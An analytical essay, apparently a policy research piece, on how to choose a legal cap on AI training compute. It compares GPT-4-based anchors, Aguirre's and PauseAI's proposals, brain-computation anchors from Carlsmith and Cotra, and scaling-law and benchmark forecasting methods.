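Epoch AI also used hardware and training duration, and estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which it labels low-precision. Given the figures above, the chips would have run at about 33% of peak performance. The two methods agree well, but both depend on unconfirmed reports that may share a source.

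An uncertainty of about a factor of two is fairly large for a legal limit, though it is small for most purposes. Epoch's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. About a third of them fall between 10^25 and Epoch's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reading "no larger than GPT-4" as 10^25 would ban nearly all of that third, while reading it as 2.1 × 10^25 would allow them. A cap at 3.4 × 10^25, the top of the hardware range, would also allow xAI's Grok-2.

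### Aguirre's move from 10^25 to 10^27

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, also started from GPT-4. He wrote that about 10^25 FLOP (10 yottaFLOP, in the unit he used) was now known to be enough for AI to match or exceed typical people across many intellectual tasks. He added that this number "may signify the threshold" between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them.

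His argument that danger begins just above this level was mostly an extrapolation. More training compute had reliably produced more capable models, and the difference between models trained with 1 and 10 yottaFLOP looked significant, so he expected another large increase to matter as well. He wrote "We simply don't know" about how far away expert-level and superhuman systems were. He was more confident about systems comparable to the best of 2023, which he considered "probably manageable" if people had the will to manage them.

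Early versions of the essay did not turn the threshold directly into a cap. In February 2024 Aguirre wrote the limit as a variable, N. A revision later that year mentions a "10 yottaFLOP training cutoff" (10^25 FLOP), but its step-by-step plan still leaves the binding limit for an international agency to negotiate. So 10^25 was at least his working figure during 2024.

In March 2025 the retitled essay, *Keep the Future Human*, set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, which governments could raise or lower. Aguirre explains in a footnote that 10^27 is more compute than has been used to train any system so far, and that a better understanding of how ability grows with compute might justify a larger or smaller number. The old figure of 10^25 remains as a reporting threshold.

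Growth in the largest models explains only part of the increase in Aguirre's cap. When Aguirre first wrote, the largest known model was GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By March 2025 it was xAI's Grok-3, released the month before, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26. The largest model's training compute had grown about 22-fold and Aguirre's cap a hundredfold, so the cap went from about half the largest model's compute to about twice. If the cap had only kept pace, it would have reached about 2.2 × 10^26.

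The best defence of the change is that the cap's purpose had narrowed. In 2023 the compute limit was the main barrier against all superhuman general AI. By 2025 Aguirre was relying on liability and licensing to deal with human-level general AI, and the cap was there mainly to stop a runaway to superintelligence. The newer plan also sets requirements below the cap. Developers start reporting at 10^25 FLOP. They can escape strict liability by showing only that a model is small if it falls below a threshold that Aguirre puts at least ten times under the cap, at 10^26 or lower. Above that threshold, they have to show that the model is weak, narrow, passive or safe to escape it, and at 10^27 they have to stop. A model at 3 × 10^26 would therefore be legal, but its developer could be liable for any harm it did.

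By March 2025 companies had released many models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and humans had not lost control of any of them in the way Aguirre feared. He wrote that AI at about the level of a typical person had been absorbed "relatively smoothly". This was evidence that 10^25 FLOP was not the threshold of uncontrollable AI, which also gave him a reason to move the number.

Counting the compute of any teacher model, as Aguirre's 2025 cap does, can't explain the increase, because a footnote in the 2023 essay already counted the computation used to prepare the data and to create any earlier networks used as ingredients. It may also make the cap only a little stricter. If each model learned from a predecessor that used a quarter as much compute, the whole chain of predecessors would add only a third to the last model's total. The addition would be much larger for a model that learned from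 the outputs of many companies' models at once.

The cap's narrower purpose is a good reason to set it higher, and two uneventful years are a reason to think 10^25 was too low, but neither shows that superintelligence needs more than 10^27 FLOP. The essay's only positive argument for 10^27 is that nobody had exceeded it yet. Choosing a level above all existing models does have a practical advantage. The first step in Aguirre's plan is for the US government to ask companies not to start any run above the cap, and in March 2025 no company would have had to abandon a finished model to comply.

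The weakness of this reasoning is that it would have worked at any time. Each generation of models that causes no catastrophe supports a higher cap, and a drafter would have reason to stop raising it only after a generation that does cause one. PauseAI has avoided this by leaving its limit at 10^25 while frontier models have come to use more than twenty times as much compute. As a result, its proposal is now much more drastic than it was at the start, at least for the companies concerned.

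### Later models make weaker anchors

A drafter working now might want to use a more recent model than GPT-4, but most leading developers no longer publish enough to calculate their models' compute. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, Epoch rates nine estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure.

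| Model | Epoch's estimate | Basis | Epoch's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Chips and duration | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Training time, chips and company statements | High-precision |

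Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest of these to check. Meta published its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, about 15.6 trillion, so anyone can calculate its training compute as 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI estimates between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the likely size of Anthropic's earlier models. Even for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Epoch's analysis of OpenAI's spending gives a range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

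When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across all the tests. When Epoch applied the method to models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above a 10^25 cap.

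Using these estimates to set a cap is also circular. A compute figure inferred from the anchor's ability is weak evidence of how much computation took place. The error also tends to make the cap dangerously generous, because an unusually efficient model scores high for the compute it used, which leads the method to overestimate that compute.

The method also doesn't work for reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These models get some of their ability from extra computation when they are used, so Epoch doesn't infer their training compute from their scores. Many of the strongest recent models are reasoning models, so outsiders can now tell less about compute at the frontier than anywhere else in the field.

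A government could fix much of this by ordering developers to report their totals, as Aguirre proposes for models above 10^25 FLOP. It would need to audit the reports, though, because a company that knew the cap would be based on its model would gain a higher cap by reporting a high figure.

The reports would also have to use the same definition of training compute. The figures above cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. The definition therefore determines which model counts as larger and how much compute a cap "at the level of GPT-5" would allow.

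### Whether any model has passed 10^27

In July 2026, Epoch AI's research summary still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half of Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP.

A year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, Epoch had not listed a larger model. This is a bit surprising, because Epoch's summary also gives a growth rate of about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, at which the record should double about every five months. That is slightly faster than the fourfold rate in Heim and Koessler's paper. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two explanations for the earlier slowdown in very large runs: companies were short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance than making the main training run bigger. Both would make the slowdown temporary, and researchers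 at Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

The shortage of chips has been easing. Lee calculated in December 2025 that a single Microsoft data centre, Fairwater Atlanta, could already complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. That is about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over two months if the whole site were used to train one model. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach more than twice that rate by the end of 2026, which would cut the time to about a month.

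So at least one company has had the hardware to exceed Aguirre's cap since December 2025 at the latest, and it is quite possible that someone has done so without announcing it. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the largest estimate in Epoch's database up to August 2026 and describes the growth as still exponential, but warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models may change. A drafter who chose 10^27 because it was above every existing model would need to check again before the law took effect, which would require the companies' cooperation.

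Grok-3 became the first known model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would have affected only one company when Aguirre published his 2025 essay. If the projection is right, it would now apply to models that several companies train routinely.

### Whether a safe level of compute stays safe

Even if the drafter knew GPT-4's compute exactly, the cap would still depend on the assumption that a level of compute that has been safe so far will remain safe. The evidence of the last two years is against this assumption.

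MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24. These figures are roughly a fifth and a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4. Both models fall below PauseAI's compute limit, and MIRI describes them as near the frontier.

They are much better than GPT-4 on hard questions. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-4 scored close to random guessing, according to Aguirre, and human experts average about 70%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the test, DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1 and OpenAI reported 80.1% for gpt-oss-120B without tools. Test scores are an imperfect guide to what a model can do in the world, and the developers tested their own models, but test conditions are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

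These two examples show that a cap set by an existing model's compute does not hold capability at that model's level. Under a cap at GPT-4's level, a developer could lawfully train a model far more capable than GPT-4. The developer could also go well beyond these two models, because the cap would allow four or five times as much compute as either of them used. GPT-4's safety record provides very little evidence about how safe such a model would be.

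A rule that counts a teacher model's compute would catch some of these cases. If larger models supplied part of the training data for R1 or gpt-oss-120B, their totals under Aguirre's rule would be higher than MIRI's figures and might exceed 10^25 FLOP. But a model can also perform better than its compute would suggest without much sign of a hidden teacher. In Epoch's check of its test-score method, Llama 3 70B, which was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, performed like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

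A newer flagship model can take less compute to train than an older one. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, and if so, a cap at the level of GPT-4.5 would have let OpenAI train GPT-5 exactly as it did. Epoch attributes the drop to OpenAI having found better returns from post-training before it had learned how to scale post-training up productively. The drop may therefore be temporary, but while it lasts, a cap set this way may not constrain new flagship models.

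Some of the extra ability also comes from computation after training. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. At the lower figure, ten thousand questions take as much computation as a training run at PauseAI's limit. Nobody used GPT-4 this way on any scale in 2023, so years of experience with it don't show that a model trained with the same compute is safe when it uses that much computation per question.

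People used GPT-4 through OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and change the model's behaviour. A cap at GPT-4's level would allow anyone to train a model of the same size and publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Aguirre points out that anyone with full access to the weights can remove the safety measures by further training. A published model is therefore a better anchor than GPT-4, since people have already had access to it in its least protected form. Llama 3.1 405B has been available for download since July 2024, and its training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is unusually well known. A cap at that level would at least be based on a reliable figure and a fairly demanding test, though better algorithms would undermine it in the same way.

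PauseAI's third condition deals with that problem by banning models that people expect to be more capable than GPT-4, whatever their size. It would have made both R1 and gpt-oss-120B illegal. But it requires someone to predict a model's ability before training, which a compute cap is supposed to avoid, and PauseAI does not say who would do this. The condition would also make the 10^25 limit mostly redundant. By 2025 developers could beat GPT-4 with less than half that much compute, so almost any competent new general model near the limit would already be illegal because of its expected ability.

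Someone who wants to hold AI at the level of GPT-4 should therefore start from the least compute known to have produced a model at that level, rather than from GPT-4's own compute. The first model to reach a given level of ability usually takes more compute than later ones, because its developers are still working out how to do it. On MIRI's figures, the cap would be below 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of what GPT-4 took. It would have to come down again whenever someone matched GPT-4 with less compute.

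## Setting the cap by comparison with the human brain

GPT-4 is a somewhat arbitrary reference point, because its training compute reflects what OpenAI could afford at the time. The human brain is a more natural one for people who want to prevent human-level AI. They can estimate how fast the brain computes, in FLOP/s, and multiply by the number of seconds a person takes to learn. They then treat the product as the training compute at which human-level AI becomes possible, and set the cap somewhere below it.

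None of the proposals described so far gets its cap this way. Aguirre comes closest, in a footnote to the February 2024 version of *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, where he takes 10^16 FLOP/s as a rough figure for the brain and 30 years as the training period. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so:

10^16 × (9.5 × 10^8) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This is close to outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Aguirre calls the match "interesting" and doesn't derive a cap from it.

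He was right not to rely on it. He puts the brain's speed at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and the lower end would give 10^24. The footnote also reports a second match, between the brain's speed and the speed needed to run GPT-4 as fast as a person thinks. This match is probably a mistake, because it rests partly on the leaked count of operations per token, which seems to be a thousand times too high. With the count corrected, running GPT-4 at seven tokens a second takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, hundreds of times below the bottom of his range.

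### How fast the brain computes

The brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can count its FLOP directly. The standard estimate comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software.

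Carlsmith puts most weight on a count of the brain's signals, which he sets out in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Brain cells called neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to model the effect of each one, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether each of the 10^11 or so neurons fires takes about the same amount of compute again. He assumes that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals don't add much, though he considers learning a significant source of uncertainty.

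Carlsmith checked this range against other methods. In one, he took a program that classifies images about as well as people do, guessed what share of the brain does the same job, and scaled up. That gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, although he describes two of the inputs as "very made-up". Scaling up from models of the retina gives 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the model. A third method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOP/s, but this may not be a strict limit for the brain, depending on how it computes.

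Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. Later researchers have mostly borrowed his figure, so its recurrence in the literature is not independent confirmation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 directly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from 10^15, raises it by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient, and allows for a factor of 100 in either direction around the result.

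Over 30 years, 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's cap. Carlsmith's main range gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and 10^21 FLOP/s would give 10^30 FLOP.

There are two reasons to be careful with these products. First, Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a brain-like system, and training usually takes far more. He cites an image classifier that needed about 10^10 FLOP to process one image and 10^19 to train. Second, his method shows only that a certain speed is enough, while someone setting a cap needs to know the minimum. He compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that 100,000 bricks are enough but not whether 50,000 would be.

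### Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report in 2020 to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She described its numbers as "very much in flux". To make the forecast, she estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons with biology that she called anchors.

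Two of the anchors count computation that has already happened in nature. The lifetime anchor counts what one human brain does from birth to age 32. It leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby is born with. The evolution anchor includes that evolution by adding up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm.

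The other four anchors use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would take to train a model that does about as much computation per second as the brain. Three differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. In the fourth, the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Cotra's weight |
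|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds to minutes | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours to days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within weeks to years | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low.

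The lifetime and evolution medians differ by a factor of ten trillion (10^13). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts the full spread even wider, at roughly 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. That paper also points out that all the anchors depend on the same estimate of the brain's speed, so an error in that estimate would affect them all.

The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is too high to be useful as a cap. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre would take about 17 trillion years to reach it at the rate Lee calculated. The anchor's critics also disagree about the number. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists alternatives up to 10^60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

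The lifetime anchor looks more usable, but much of its median comes from judgement. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 32 years of computation is only about 10^24 FLOP, so Cotra's median is 10,000 times the simple product. According to Epoch AI, she thought low figures implausible for two reasons. Human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a substantial chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays StarCraft II, would already be transformative, and AlphaStar plainly wasn't. Both are sensible reasons to raise the estimate, but neither establishes by how much. A drafter who accepted the simple product would choose a cap below 10^24, while one who accepted Cotra's median could set one ten times higher than Aguirre's 10^27.

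### Whether brains and computers can be compared at all

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that this whole approach is mistaken. He thinks we can learn almost nothing about how much of a resource an AI will need from how much the brain uses, because the two use it so differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He thinks computation is no better a basis for comparison and only seems better because people know less about how brains use it.

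Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a vast number of slow steps in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. Yudkowsky infers that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses less computation than the brain. How much less depends on what researchers know about building minds, which changes every year and can't be worked out from biology.

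An AI system trained with as much computation as a human brain performs can have very different abilities from a person. If Aguirre's arithmetic is right, training GPT-4 took about as much computation as a person's brain performs in 30 years. But GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, while someone who read without stopping for 30 years, at three or four words a second, would get through only about 3 billion words. GPT-4 had far broader knowledge than any person but, as Aguirre acknowledged, still couldn't reason reliably through many steps.

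Cotra's defenders reply that she offered the anchors as a rough upper limit, not as a description of how developers will build transformative AI. By the time developers can afford that much computation, somebody will probably have used it to build transformative AI or found a cheaper way. They also reject the comparison with watts, because AI has become steadily more capable as developers have used more computation, and nobody has found a similar pattern for electric power. AI began to show insect-like abilities, for example, at about the time it used as much computation as an insect's brain.

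Yudkowsky doubted even the upper limit, because he suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond that level. Developers have since scaled them up with great success, so Cotra's defenders seem to be right on this point. But their defence doesn't help with setting a cap, because if the anchors are upper limits, the real requirement could be far lower. A cap set by an anchor would then allow what it was meant to prevent.

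In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers have already discovered how to build such an AI and have had about three years to make it efficient.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but chooses figures near the bottom of each range. He then argues that modelling neurons is a wasteful way to get what they compute, just as a laptop would do vastly more work multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a "very conservative upper bound". The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

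If such an AI also learned as efficiently as a child, training it would take little compute too. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a sixteenth of MIRI's cap and too little for any cap in the usual range to prevent. A hundred of these graphics cards could do that much in about three months at full speed.

Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts based on brain computation, disputed this in the comments. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, dense grids of numbers, and the brain's connections are sparse. Cannell thinks running a brain-like model on such hardware would take more like 10^17 FLOP/s, and that moving data in and out of memory would require about 100 cards. Byrnes answered that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. In June 2024, after a reader reminded him that some people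 have memorised thousands of books, he conceded that his estimate of about 10 gigabytes might be ten times too low, but he didn't change his headline probabilities.

Byrnes is describing algorithms that nobody has invented yet, and 75% seems too confident for an estimate with so many uncertain steps. But even a 10% chance that human-level AI needs only 6 × 10^22 FLOP would be a serious problem for a cap at 10^24 or above, at least once researchers find the right algorithms.

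### How the forecast has held up

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. She moved it to around 2040 in 2022, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), finds that even 2040 now looks late, and traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Computing power also grew faster than she had expected, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. An updated version of the model that uses the newer growth rates predicts human-level AI in about 2030.

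Alexander judges the anchors themselves fairly favorably. He notes that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours to days. He also notes that he had understood Yudkowsky to be predicting a completely new approach to AI, and that none has appeared.

This defence works for a forecast but not for a cap. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement moves the predicted date by only about three years, and even the gap between the lifetime and evolution medians amounts to less than 13 years of growth. In a cap, an error of a factor of 1,000 could mean setting the limit at 10^27 when it should be 10^24.

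The anchors also go out of date, because they are based on 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the lifetime anchor's median would fall from 10^28 to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP after six years, which is less than the compute used to train GPT-4.

A drafter can find a brain-based argument for almost any cap, and the method is mainly useful for showing how wide the uncertainty is. It can't show that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would reach human ability, and it can't show that one trained with 10^24 FLOP must fall short, since a human brain may reach that ability with about 10^24.

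## Estimating the dangerous level from scaling trends

A drafter can measure how models' abilities have grown with training compute, extend the trend to estimate how much compute would produce dangerous abilities, and set the cap somewhere below that amount. This method uses the record of models that developers have already trained, which is the best evidence available and which brain comparisons make little use of.

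Nobody can measure danger directly, so the method has three steps. It estimates a model's prediction error from its training compute, its test scores from its prediction error, and what it could do in the world from its test scores. Researchers understand the first step fairly well, the second much less, and the third hardly at all.

### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. To measure its error, or loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They average this value over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions.

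Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by limited training text.

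For any amount of compute, one split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. The team tested its predicted split by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (the source of the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter in earlier examples). That took about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points more than Gopher, yet a compute cap would not distinguish between the two models.

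The constants in the formula were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again, and got a floor of 1.82 and different values for the other constants. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early.

With the best split between parameters and tokens, the two versions give these losses:

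| Training compute | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.77 | 1.86 |

The table covers the whole usual range of proposed caps, and the loss falls smoothly but only slightly across it. With the original constants, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from about 15% to about 17%. These numbers don't show how much compute it would take to train a model that could design a pathogen or run a research programme.

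Applying the formula at 10^27 FLOP also means extrapolating far beyond the data. Chinchilla, the largest run the team used to check its predictions, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that scaling laws made compute look like a simple measure of how advanced a model is, and cites earlier warnings that equating training compute with reasoning ability is a category error. That error is in how people interpret the laws, which predict only the loss.

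### Comparing the error with a human standard

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a "direct approach" to giving the loss a practical meaning. They use it to estimate how much of a model's output an expert would have to read before being confident that a human didn't write it. They assume that if the expert can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model is at least as competent at the task as the people it imitates. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example that if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a code repository, the AI can program.

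The calculation uses the gap between the model's loss and the floor, which in information theory is the average evidence per token available to an ideal judge about who wrote the text. At 10^24 FLOP the gap is about 0.22 with the original constants. A judge who starts out undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2, so the judge needs roughly 2.2 / 0.22, or ten tokens. At 10^27 FLOP the gap is about 0.077 and the judge needs about 29 tokens.

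Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor". With a factor of 50, the model trained with 10^27 FLOP would fool an expert for about 1,400 tokens, the length of a short article.

To get a compute requirement, they run the calculation backwards from a chosen length. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes a typical scientific paper as about 5,600 tokens. It puts the median slowdown factor at 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290, all from a poll of its own staff. A simplified version of the calculation then gives:

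| Slowdown factor | Compute needed, original constants | Compute needed, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 53 | 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 10 | 3 × 10^35 FLOP | 6 × 10^32 FLOP |

The results differ by about eleven powers of ten, mostly because of one guess about how observant people are. Correcting the constants alone lowers the middle estimate a hundredfold. The choice of length matters just as much. With the original constants, fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute, and Epoch AI's 80% range for the required length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

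In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which introduced the method, Barnett gave a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of about 10^40. However, he thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor, in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. That would remove some of the guesswork, but the length would still have to be guessed.

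Another problem is that the method gives only an upper limit on the dangerous level, because passing as an expert is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would make. Similarly, an AI could be very good at science, or at breaking into computers, while its writing is obviously a machine's. The dangerous level could therefore be far below the calculated one, as with Cotra's anchors.

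Epoch AI adjusts for this by multiplying the distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in powers of ten, by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. It had already adjusted the estimates because some implied that existing models should have transformed the economy. With these changes, and with projections for spending, chips and algorithms, the interactive model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. The five-sevenths factor is a judgement, and a drafter who used two-sevenths would reduce the same 10^32 requirement to 10^27.

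*Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method by the research group Convergence Analysis, found that the forecast dates were fairly sensitive to both guessed parameters and that using the corrected constants made the dates earlier. As with Cotra's forecast, errors in the compute requirement matter much more for setting a cap than for forecasting a date.

### From error to test scores

The more common approach is to connect the loss to scores on tests. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain how a small change in loss can become a large change in a score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it gets every token of the answer right. Treating the tokens as independent, they approximate its accuracy as:

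accuracy = e^(−gap × T)

"Gap" is again the loss above the floor, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. With the original Chinchilla constants, increasing training compute from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would raise accuracy from 80% to 93% on one-token answers and from 11% to 46% on ten-token answers. On hundred-token answers, the larger model would still be right only about once in 2,000 attempts.

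The same improvement can therefore look minor, dramatic or non-existent, depending on the test. A drafter who tested only for long dangerous tasks might see no improvement until fairly late. Progress can also seem to have stopped when a model is close to a perfect score, because halving its remaining errors then takes about 90 times as much training compute.

Results on real tests follow predictable curves only some of the time. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula could predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from training compute, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. But Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at 46 tasks and found that such laws worked reliably on only 39% of them, according to the blog post *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*.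 On the others, results were noisy, rose and fell, or got worse with scale. The post also suggests that different people might not agree on which curves count as predictable, so the 39% is somewhat uncertain. Still, a drafter worried about one particular skill can't assume that it will follow the average trend.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models. The newer models were repeatedly hidden to see how well the older ones predicted their scores on six tests. Three methods started from training compute and three from the model's release date. In each group, one method predicted test scores directly. The other two first predicted a general measure of ability, either the main pattern across many tests or a rating based on which of two answers people preferred.

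For the leading models, the best method that used compute predicted scores with a typical error of about 10.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the best method that used release date. The difference may not mean much, because these figures come from few models and test periods as short as two months. Still, release date predicted scores at least as well as compute did, which is a slight problem for a cap based on compute. Release date probably does well because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs.

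When Pimpale and colleagues went on to forecast the scores of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, they dropped compute because developers no longer published it for most leading models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and agents with only basic tools and instructions would solve 54%. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give a drafter only the date when agents reach a given score, not a FLOP figure.

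The gap between 54% and 87% also matters. In the paper's own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple set-up. Another team got the same model to solve 62.2% with a better set-up and no extra training. A cap based on the first result would have allowed a model that could solve nearly twice as many problems as the people setting the cap expected.

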